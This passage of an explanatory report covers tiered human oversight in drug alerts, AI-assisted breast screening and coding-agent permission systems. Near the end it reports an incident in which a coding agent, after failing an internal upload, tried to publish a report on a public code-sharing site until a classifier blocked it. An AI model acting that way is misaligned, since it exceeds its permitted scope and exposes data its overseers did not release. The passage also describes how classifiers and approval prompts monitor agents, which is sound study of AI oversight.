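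The figures for individual interactions suggest that doctors had got used to overriding the whole tier. Drugs that speed up a liver enzyme called CYP3A4 can make other medicines stop working. Pharmacists saw a need to intervene in 17.8% of the overrides they reviewed for this interaction, compared with 1.1% for the most common anticoagulant alert. If doctors had been judging each alert on its merits, they should have overridden the CYP3A4 alerts less often, but they overrode 92.4% of each type. Pharmacists reviewed only 107 of the CYP3A4 overrides, so the 17.8% is approximate, but even half that would be eight times the rate for the anticoagulant alert.

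Doctors overrode the top tier of alerts almost equally often in Leuven and at the centre that Edrees and colleagues studied, but pharmacists thought nearly all of the overrides in Leuven were right, while reviewers thought nearly all of those at the other centre were wrong. The two groups may have used different standards. A pharmacist who does a daily check and rarely finds anything wrong could also become complacent and let bad overrides stand.

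### Making people respond

If people dismiss alerts without thinking, software could require a more deliberate action than clicking "OK". The Leuven hospital required a password, and users still overrode alerts at a high rate. However, most of those alerts should have been overridden, and the hospital had no comparison group to show whether the password reduced overrides.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested the idea by randomly assigning 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts about giving warfarin, an anticoagulant, with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. This combination can cause serious bleeding. The control group saw the commercial system's ordinary message, while the other group had to respond to the alert before continuing. According to a summary of the trial's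 registration by Syfrah (2009), the new alert asked prescribers to give a reason for overriding it.

The result was slightly worse with the demanding alert. Clinicians who saw it avoided reordering the drug that had triggered it, as the researchers wanted, in 114 of 464 cases (25%), compared with 154 of 560 (28%) in the control group. The adjusted odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with the new alert, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 2.16, so the true effect could have been a moderate benefit, a moderate harm or nothing, though a large benefit is unlikely. A person can type a reason while thinking about something else, just as the plant operators wrote down readings without noticing what they were.

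A much larger study from Shanghai appears to contradict this. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers all 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions that software flagged in 2024 at a hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat disorders. "Irrational" here means that a prescription breaks one of the software's rules. The software sorted flagged prescriptions into three levels and required more of the doctor at each successive level.

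| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share that the hospital did not issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The mandatory level blocked unrevised prescriptions, so its 96.91%, like the 100% in Boston, reflects the system's design. Tang and colleagues left the levels out of their statistical model of what predicted success because including them would have been tautological.

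The jump from 0.99% to 54.2% is more interesting, since doctors could get past a warning by giving a reason. But the levels contained different prescriptions, and doctors found some mistakes much easier to fix than others. They revised or withdrew 67.8% of prescriptions with the wrong dose or frequency, which usually needs only a new number, but just 1.7% of those where the drug didn't match the recorded diagnosis. Tang and colleagues don't say how these types of mistake were divided among the levels. If dose errors were mostly warnings and diagnosis errors mostly reminders, much of the difference would be due to the type of mistake rather than to requiring doctors to respond.

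In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists revised the dose rule for mometasone, a nasal spray for allergies, in children aged 3 to 11. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions a month for the wrong dose of mometasone, but in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, the hospital stopped 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this reason, and these made up more than a third of all the prescriptions it stopped. Without the mometasone alerts, its overall success rate would have been 24% rather than 33%. The rate rose after April mainly because the software had started to flag a common mistake that doctors were willing to correct. Safety improved because of a better rule, not because doctors became more attentive.

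Strom and colleagues' trial is better evidence on whether forcing a response changes behaviour, because it assigned alerts to clinicians at random. But it tested only one pair of drugs, and requiring a reason might work better where the correction is simple, such as changing a dose.

### What a hard stop costs

In another randomised trial, which began in August 2006, Strom's group at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stronger alert for the interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom called this interaction "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

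The 1,981 clinicians in the trial received either a phone call from a pharmacist, which was the hospitals' usual safeguard, or what the researchers called a "nearly hard stop". This was a window telling clinicians that the order could not go ahead, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*. They could override it only by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist.

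The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the nearly hard stop, and to 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. No other overridable alert described here had such a large effect in a randomised comparison, but clinicians still ordered the drug after 43% of the nearly hard stops.

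The trial ended early, after six months, because four patients had to wait for drugs they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. Penn Medicine says none of them came to harm. Some of the delays lasted up to three days because the prescriber became distracted, according to The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health column. The ethics board had at first been reluctant to allow the trial because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

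At the control group's rate, clinicians would have made the desired response to about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the nearly hard stop produced about 85 more, with one known delay for every 21 of these. Whether the extra responses justified the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, but the trial's main measure was what doctors ordered, not what happened to patients. That measure could have counted a dangerous delay as a success, because a doctor who forgot to reorder an essential drug would also have met the criterion of not reordering it within ten minutes.

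In the expected-value model, a complete block catches every error among the orders it stops, but it also overturns every correct order among them. If π is the share of blocked orders that are really wrong, *s* is the harm of a wrong order and *h* is the harm of blocking a correct one, then a block does more good than harm when:

π·s > (1 − π)·h

If a wrong order does ten times as much harm as a needless block, blocking prevents more harm than it causes when more than one in 11 of the blocked orders is wrong. The former hard stops that Edrees and colleagues studied would easily meet that threshold, because reviewers found a good reason for only one override in 193. Leuven's alerts about two anticoagulants would fall well short, because blocking the 8,159 orders that pharmacists reviewed would have stopped 88 dangerous orders and 8,071 that were probably fine. For blocking to be worthwhile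 there, a dangerous order would have to do about 92 times as much harm as a needless block. A needless block could delay the new drug for patients switching anticoagulants, which may put them at risk of a clot.

Severe harm therefore justifies a hard stop only if the rule that triggers it is right most of the time or the harm it prevents is enormous. This gives organisations a reason to use hard stops sparingly. Powers and colleagues systematically reviewed the research on hard stops in 2018 and presented their review in the American Medical Informatics Association's webinar *Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems* (2020). They concluded that hard stops have an important role but need careful testing with users and monitoring for harm, TechTarget reported. In one of the studies they reviewed, clinicians accepted the hard stops well, probably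 because there were so few, which is another reason to use them sparingly.

Dayos, the software company whose agent handles IT requests, bars the agent from making security changes, which is a kind of hard stop. The downside is smaller than in a hospital, because an engineer can make the change instead and no patient is waiting for medicine.

### Who grants the exceptions

Some patients need a combination that the software blocks. Penn Medicine says about 300 of its patients a year receive both warfarin and the antibiotic, in some cases for good reasons, such as HIV. A hospital that uses hard stops therefore needs someone to oversee exceptions, and that person's attention may also lapse.

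For warnings, its middle alert level, the Shanghai hospital gave this job to its pharmacists. If a doctor gave a reason for not revising a prescription and a pharmacist was online, the software sent the prescription to the pharmacist. The hospital issued it if the pharmacist approved it or did not answer within 30 seconds. This default turned approval into monitoring, because after 30 seconds the prescription went ahead unless the pharmacist had stopped it.

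Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 of the 25,844 prescriptions for which doctors gave reasons, or about 5%. The hospital issued 97% of the prescriptions that came with a reason, so a doctor who typed something could be fairly sure the patient would get the drug.

Of the 1,384 prescriptions that went to a pharmacist, 295 (21%) got no answer within the 30-second limit. The hospital issued 221 of those but not the other 74. Tang and colleagues do not explain why, though the doctors may have changed their minds. When pharmacists answered, they objected to about a fifth of the prescriptions. If they would have objected to the same share of those that timed out, the limit prevented about 60 objections.

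A pharmacist's objection wasn't final either, and it rarely stopped a prescription unless the doctor accepted it. Doctors could reject an objection by giving another reason, and did so for 60 of the 220 prescriptions that pharmacists objected to. The hospital issued 58 of those 60, but only 23 of the 160 for which doctors accepted the objection.

Thirty seconds is enough to spot a dose ten times too high, but probably not to look up a patient's history. Holding each prescription until a pharmacist answered would have kept unread ones from going out, but it would have risked the kind of delay that ended the Pennsylvania trial. In a busy outpatient clinic, most of those delays would be an inconvenience. A hospital could hold only the prescriptions where a wrong drug would do much more harm than a late one, and let the rest go through when the time runs out.

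## What happens to cases given less human review?

Tiered oversight frees time to check some cases more closely by checking others less, so judging it also requires finding out what happens in the lower tiers. The best evidence comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to tiered reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists, then waited two years to see which cancers each method had missed.

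### The MASAI trial

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether one would be enough for most women. It ran at four sites from April 2021 to December 2022, and its analysis covers 105,915 women. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI group's mammograms were handled:

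1. Commercial software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its calibration aimed to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. If the software failed to produce a score, the woman got the usual two readers.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to display the marks only after reading the image themselves.
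4. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% as "extra-high risk". Radiologists were supposed to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Their number is the best available measure of how many cancers the readers missed, although some grew only after the screening.

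| | Two readers for everyone | AI-supported tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women recalled | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group. Few oversight schemes can offer such a measure from real patients. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

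The AI group therefore needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers. For every 1,000 readings, they found 5.5 cancers, compared with 2.4 in the control group.

### What "non-inferior" means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. This suits a method whose main attraction is saving labour, since it only has to be about as good as what it replaces. The researchers set the margin at 20%. The control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so tiered reading could have had up to about 2.11 per 1,000, or 35 more per 100,000 women, and still have counted as non-inferior.

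For tiered reading to pass, the results had to make an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate implausible. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so tiered reading narrowly passed.

The result does not establish that tiered reading reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases" and a 12% reduction, but chance could easily produce the difference between 93 cancers and 82. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

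The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Apart from chance differences, the other 65 must be cancers that would otherwise have been found later or would never have harmed the woman. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive early cancers, which is reassuring, and the next round of screening should show how many of the extra cancers the radiologists had simply found sooner.

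Other organisations could copy the design. Before reducing human checking, an insurer could state how many extra errors it would accept in return for the labour saved, then run the existing and reduced checks side by side. Choosing this margin is a value judgement, and almost any scheme would pass if the margin were generous enough.

### Tiers did not find the extra cancers

No mammogram in the AI group had more readers than it would have had in the control group. Those with a score of 10 had two, as usual, and nearly all the others had one. Redistributing readers therefore can't by itself explain why readers in the AI group found more cancers. The software's scores and marks probably helped them do so. MASAI tested the tiers and this extra help together, so separating their effects would take another group of women, such as one in which two readers examined every mammogram with the AI's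 scores and marks.

A German study suggests how many more cancers would be missed if screening dropped the second reader without adding AI. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the software's results. The radiologists and the software together found 115 cancers. The average radiologist found 76.5% of these, and pairs of radiologists found 91.3%.

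The loss in MASAI may have been small even if the software gave single readers no help, because few of the cancers that radiologists can find have low scores. In Norwegian data from the same version of the software, 13% of the cancers found at screening had scores below 10. If that also held for MASAI's control group, about 34 of its 262 cancers would have been in the single-reader tier. At the German rates, using one reader instead of two would have lost five or six of them. That is small next to a gain of 76, so women with low scores could have done slightly worse without it showing in the trial's totals.

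The published comparison can't settle this because the software didn't score the control group's mammograms. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team is now running the software on those images. It will then be able to compare women with similar scores in the two groups.

Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to create what they call a "beneficial bias", which relies on the low-prevalence effect. A radiologist who sees that a mammogram has a low score should be less inclined to recall a healthy woman, and one who sees a score of 10 should be less inclined to dismiss a faint shadow. Showing the scores accepts some loss of vigilance in the lower tier in order to increase it in the top tier.

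Giving low-risk cases less review is attractive when the sorting is good. In the Norwegian data, 6.1% of the mammograms with a score of 10 belonged to women with a screen-detected or interval cancer, compared with 0.19% of the rest, a 32-fold difference. But these scores sort cases by probability, and a low score does not make a missed cancer less severe. MASAI had no tier for cases where an error was unlikely but would be especially dangerous. It therefore supports the prediction that raising prevalence in the top tier helps, but provides little evidence on whether people stay alert when a tier contains severe but rare errors.

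MASAI's radiologists used their own judgment, recalling only 38.9% of the women the software flagged as extra-high risk, even though they were instructed to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Most of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening mammograms a year, and they could learn from follow-up tests whether a recall had been right. Overseers with less practice and no feedback may defer more to the software.

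Screening with AI found 20% more cancers than screening without it among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists' growing trust in the software may be one reason. That trust could turn into complacency, and a trial lasting under two years may be too short to reveal it.

### Images labelled normal

Germany's PRAIM study provides more direct evidence about how people treat cases that software has declared safe. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Every mammogram still had two readers. Radiologists chose for themselves whether to use software that did two things:

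- It tagged the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the list of work to be done. Over the whole study, this was 56.7% of them.
- It provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read the image without help. If the radiologist then judged it unsuspicious, an alert appeared, showed the suspicious area and asked for a second look.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used the software and 5.7 when neither did. The recall rate was about the same.

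Radiologists saw the safety-net alert for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group (fewer than 1%) and changed their assessment in 1,077 of those cases (48%), a far higher acceptance rate than for most drug alerts. Doctors later diagnosed cancer in 204 of these 1,077 women. The alert was rare, appeared only when the software and the radiologist disagreed, and pointed to a spot that the radiologist could inspect.

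The radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading images tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds for untagged images and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. The shorter time doesn't prove complacency, because the images tagged normal were probably easier and the study couldn't time the control group. Speed was also part of the software's purpose, since it listed normal-tagged images separately for faster reading.

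A better test is what readers found in those images. The software also analysed the control group's mammograms, without showing anyone the results, so the published counts allow a comparison:

| Images the software classed as normal | AI group | Control group (tag hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled for tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
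| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

At the control group's rate, readers in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers in these images instead of 20. Readers who saw the tag may have searched less carefully, but they referred just as many of these women for discussion and recalled slightly more of them, which is not what people would do if they were barely checking the images. The counts are also small and unadjusted, and in many cases only one of the two readers could see the tag.

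The radiologists' choice of software also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Some read the normal-tagged images in the AI viewer, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their statistical plan to correct for this. If the choice also depended on how suspicious a tagged image looked, it could account for some of the 16 missing cancers. Interval cancers would be more informative, but the study did not yet have follow-up data on them.

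The safety net can't make up for careless reading of images tagged normal. It alerts the radiologist only to images that the software rates as highly suspicious, so a cancer in an image tagged normal never triggers an alert. If the radiologist relies on the tag, nothing else in the software will catch the mistake.

### Where the sorting fails

The level of human review depends on the AI's score, and newer software does not necessarily catch what older software missed. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018. MASAI used version 1.7, and version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024. Two radiologists had originally read each mammogram without AI.

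| Share of cancers with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers (200) | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The new version was better at giving high scores to cancers that radiologists had already found, but no better with those they had missed. An organisation that tests its sorting only against errors its staff have caught would see only the improvement and conclude that the update had helped with all cases.

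The second row also doesn't show how many individual scores changed. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 with the update and 24 dropped below 10. Under MASAI's rules, the version a clinic had installed would have changed the number of readers for nearly a quarter of these women.

Some of these cancers were probably invisible or absent at the time of the mammogram, so not all of the low scores were mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers. The radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 31.1%, so more human review would not have helped most of the others.

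Software can also give low scores to dangerous cancers that radiologists can see. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, the software missed 13 of the 115 cancers. Four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type that does not respond to hormone treatment. They had scores of 2, 6, 7 and 9, and radiologists found all four. The nine invasive cancers that only the software found were a less aggressive type.

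Four cancers are too few to show a general weakness, and MASAI found more triple-negative cancers in its AI group than in its control group (16 compared with 6). But the four cancers illustrate a problem with basing tiers on a single score. The score reflects how likely an image is to contain cancer, not how fast that cancer would kill, so a missed error can do the most harm to a patient in the lowest tier.

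### Scans that no person reads

In MASAI and PRAIM, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A human-out-of-the-loop tier would let the software clear some mammograms alone. Researchers can estimate how many cancers this would miss by running the software on mammograms that radiologists have already read and counting the cancers among those it clears.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* made this calculation for the 70% of Norwegian mammograms that a different AI scoring method rated least suspicious. Larsen and colleagues' data allow the same calculation for scores of 1 to 7, which cover about 68%.

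| | Larsen, version 1.7 | Larsen, version 2.1 | Least suspicious 70% of 1,017,208 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms the software would clear | 80,136 | 80,483 | About 712,000 |
| Cancers in them that radiologists had found | 32 | 10 | 107 |
| Interval cancers in them | 61 | 67 | 625 |
| All cancers per 1,000 cleared | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The second row counts the cancers that radiologists had found but automatic clearing would have missed. In the largest dataset, that is one cancer for about every 6,700 mammograms cleared, which would have saved about 13,300 readings. Automatic clearing would have made no difference to the interval cancers, because the radiologists had missed those too. Version 2.1 would have cleared 10 of the cancers that radiologists had found, far fewer than the 32 that version 1.7 would have cleared.

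Both radiologists had independently rated 12 of the 107 lost cancers as at least moderately suspicious. It would be embarrassing for a programme to have to explain to those women why nobody had looked at their images.

Eisemann and colleagues modelled the same change for PRAIM. If no radiologist had read the normal-tagged mammograms, the AI group would have missed the 20 cancers found in them, but its cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. However, much of the advantage came from the safety net, which a hospital could install while keeping its readers. It is therefore fairer to compare removing readers from normal-tagged mammograms with AI-supported reading of every mammogram, which found slightly more cancers but required a much larger workload.

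Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested partly autonomous breast cancer screening on current patients in Córdoba, Spain. The software labelled low-risk examinations normal by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the trial included 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. Radiologists' workload fell by more than 60% and the cancer detection rate rose by over 15%, but recalls rose by around 14%, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

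In this paired trial, each woman's examination went through both the new method and ordinary double reading. This is a safe way to test leaving some cases unreviewed, because radiologists still read the cases the software would have cleared, and any cancer they find counts against the software. However, the trial did not show what happens once double reading stops. As in MASAI, the extra cancers were found in cases that people read with the software's help, not in those it cleared.

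Official advice on breast screening is more cautious than these results might suggest. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Italian guideline panel suggests using AI to choose between one and two human readers, which keeps a person in every case. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and concluded that the evidence supports AI for triage and as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement. It recommends testing the software locally before use because accuracy varied so much between studies.

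Fully autonomous screening has gone further for diabetic eye disease. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software screened for retinal damage without a specialist checking its results. The software met the targets the trial had set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its sensitivity was 87.2%, so it missed about one in eight people with the disease. Whether that is acceptable depends on the care patients would otherwise have had. The software is a large improvement on no eye examination, but it may be worse than an examination by a good specialist.

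### How many cleared cases to audit

When nobody reviews a case, an error comes to light only if it causes harm that people can trace back to the decision. Missed breast cancers are unusually easy to trace because cancer registries record nearly every diagnosis, and researchers can match these records to earlier mammograms. Most organisations have nothing similar. If an insurer's software wrongly rejects a claim, the customer may complain, but a customer who is paid too much probably won't, so an insurer that relied on complaints to find errors would miss most overpayments.

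Even with registries, results can take years. MASAI's last participants had their mammograms in December 2022, and Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer results in January 2026. By then, version 2.1 of the software had been available for a year. The developer of the AI used in PRAIM updated its models three times during the study.

An error rate measured at one site may not apply at another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software needed a new threshold when researchers ran it at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, because the new cases differed from the earlier ones. A threshold that clears the safest 70% of cases in one place may clear a larger and riskier share elsewhere.

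The faster alternative is for people to check a random sample of the cleared cases. Random selection matters because an auditor who checks only the most suspicious cleared cases will find more errors per hour but can't tell how many remain in the others. That auditor would never have seen the triple-negative cancer with a score of 2.

Under the 3/n rule described earlier, an audit needs about 3,000 cases when one in 1,000 is wrong. The exact formula can also account for an auditor who misses some errors. If a share *p* of cleared cases are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one error is:

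1 − (1 − p)^n

For this to be at least 95%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If the error rate *p* is one in 1,000, which is close to the total cancer rate in the Norwegian mammograms that software would have cleared, the required sample size *n* is 2,995. This assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor recognises only a share *d* of errors, *p* is replaced by *p·d*. In Subelack and colleagues' study, radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31.1% of mammograms from women with interval cancers. If an auditor recognised the same share of errors, the sample would have to be more than three times as large.

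| Purpose of the audit, if one case in 1,000 is wrong | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one error, with a perfect auditor | 2,995 |
| The same, if the auditor recognises 31.1% of errors | About 9,600 |
| Estimating the error rate to within 0.5 per 1,000 either way, with a perfect auditor | About 15,000 |

Finding one error shows only that errors exist. An organisation needs the sample in the last row to learn whether the error rate is nearer to 0.5 or 1.5 per 1,000. An auditor looking for about three errors in 3,000 cases is also subject to the low-prevalence effect.

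Auditing a fixed percentage of cases can be misleading. Suppose a screening programme lets software clear 70,000 mammograms a year, of which 70 are wrong, and audits 1% of them. About half the time, the 700 audited mammograms would include none of the errors, so even a perfect auditor would report none. Checking 3,000 would raise the chance of including at least one error to about 95%, and would still take little work compared with the 140,000 readings the programme has saved.

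Smaller organisations have more difficulty checking enough cases to find rare errors. Dayos, a software company that lets an agent handle password resets, audits a sample every two weeks. If one in 1,000 resets were wrong, a sample of 3,000 would very likely include an error, but a reviewer checking 50 each time would need more than two years to check that many. The company would probably have changed the agent's underlying model before then, and the count would have to start again.

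## Do approval tiers work for AI agents?

Many software developers now spend part of their day approving the actions of AI coding agents. A developer gives the agent a goal, such as fixing a bug, and it reads files, edits code and runs commands on the developer's computer. A mistake can delete files, publish a password or take down a live service, so the agent stops to ask permission, sometimes hundreds of times in a session.

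### How a coding agent asks for permission

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a test fails. The agent proposes a command, and the software waits for the developer to approve it, reject it, or tell the software not to ask again about commands of that kind. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked before running commands or modifying files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

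These prompts can be hard to judge even for a developer who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and found that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information (some involved both). A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows everything in that script to run.

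In March 2026 Anthropic described a replacement called auto mode, which sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Check before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tools | Reading and searching files | None |
| Edits within the project | Changing the project's own code | None, because developers can review the changes and restore earlier versions |
| Everything else | Running commands, using the web or outside services, changing files elsewhere | An automated classifier |

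The classifier is an AI model that sees the developer's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, and reasons at length only about actions that look suspicious. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

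Tiered oversight normally reserves human approval for the most dangerous actions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, follows this pattern. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it requires confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines high-risk tasks. Auto mode instead has software review the most dangerous tier, and a person gets involved mainly when the software flags an action. Unless the developer is watching, most actions are human-out-of-the-loop.

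Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Version 2.1.283 later extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with an experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The classifier judged the same commands.

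| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers therefore had a catch rate of 13.6%, compared with 89% for the classifier. (Anthropic published the numbers blocked and the two cells where tester and classifier disagreed. The rest follow by subtraction.)

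The testers would also have added very little as a second check. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Stopping every command that either the classifier or a tester flagged would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate didn't change. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading them. It is closely related to alert fatigue, but the prompts come from the agent the person is supposed to be checking.

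Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, though. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, or how many testers saw it late. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them reaches the fiftieth sooner than someone who studies each one, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start.

Fatigue within a session cannot explain most of the failure either, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. On these figures, an organisation that could keep every approver that fresh would still catch only about 17% of dangerous commands.

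Other features of the experiment could have made the testers look worse than real developers. They were working on somebody else's code, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Each saw only one planted command, so they couldn't learn from an earlier mistake. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

Anthropic also developed the classifier it was evaluating, and it benefits commercially if agents can work for longer without interruption. The announcement reports how many dangerous commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, but not how many harmless ones. The classifier probably didn't score well just by blocking nearly everything, since it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's test on ordinary work in March. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is also so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it. But 13.6%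 is a poor estimate of how often developers would stop a command that was about to delete their own company's database.

### Approving commands but rejecting plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without thinking, but careful users would also approve most requests, because most are harmless.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that gives approval decisions to a separate AI agent. In one snapshot of its use inside OpenAI, the reviewing agent approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%. In a separate test, it rejected 90.3% of invented cases in which a coding agent went too far. A reviewer can therefore approve a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do and still catch most dangerous actions.

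The same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they are evidently reading at least some of them. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and are written in ordinary language, and developers usually have an opinion about how to do the job. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans.

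Checking an agent's plan can't replace checking its actions either. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked it. No plan would have mentioned the public site, because the agent only came up with that step after the upload failed. Developers may overlook this risk, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

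Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules allowing certain commands. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

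An organisation that requires approval for every action may therefore have nobody approving actions in some sessions. Even a mediocre classifier is an improvement for a developer who would otherwise have turned the prompts off. It compares much less favourably with a developer who reads every prompt, and Anthropic said in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for such people.

### Harm in flagged sessions

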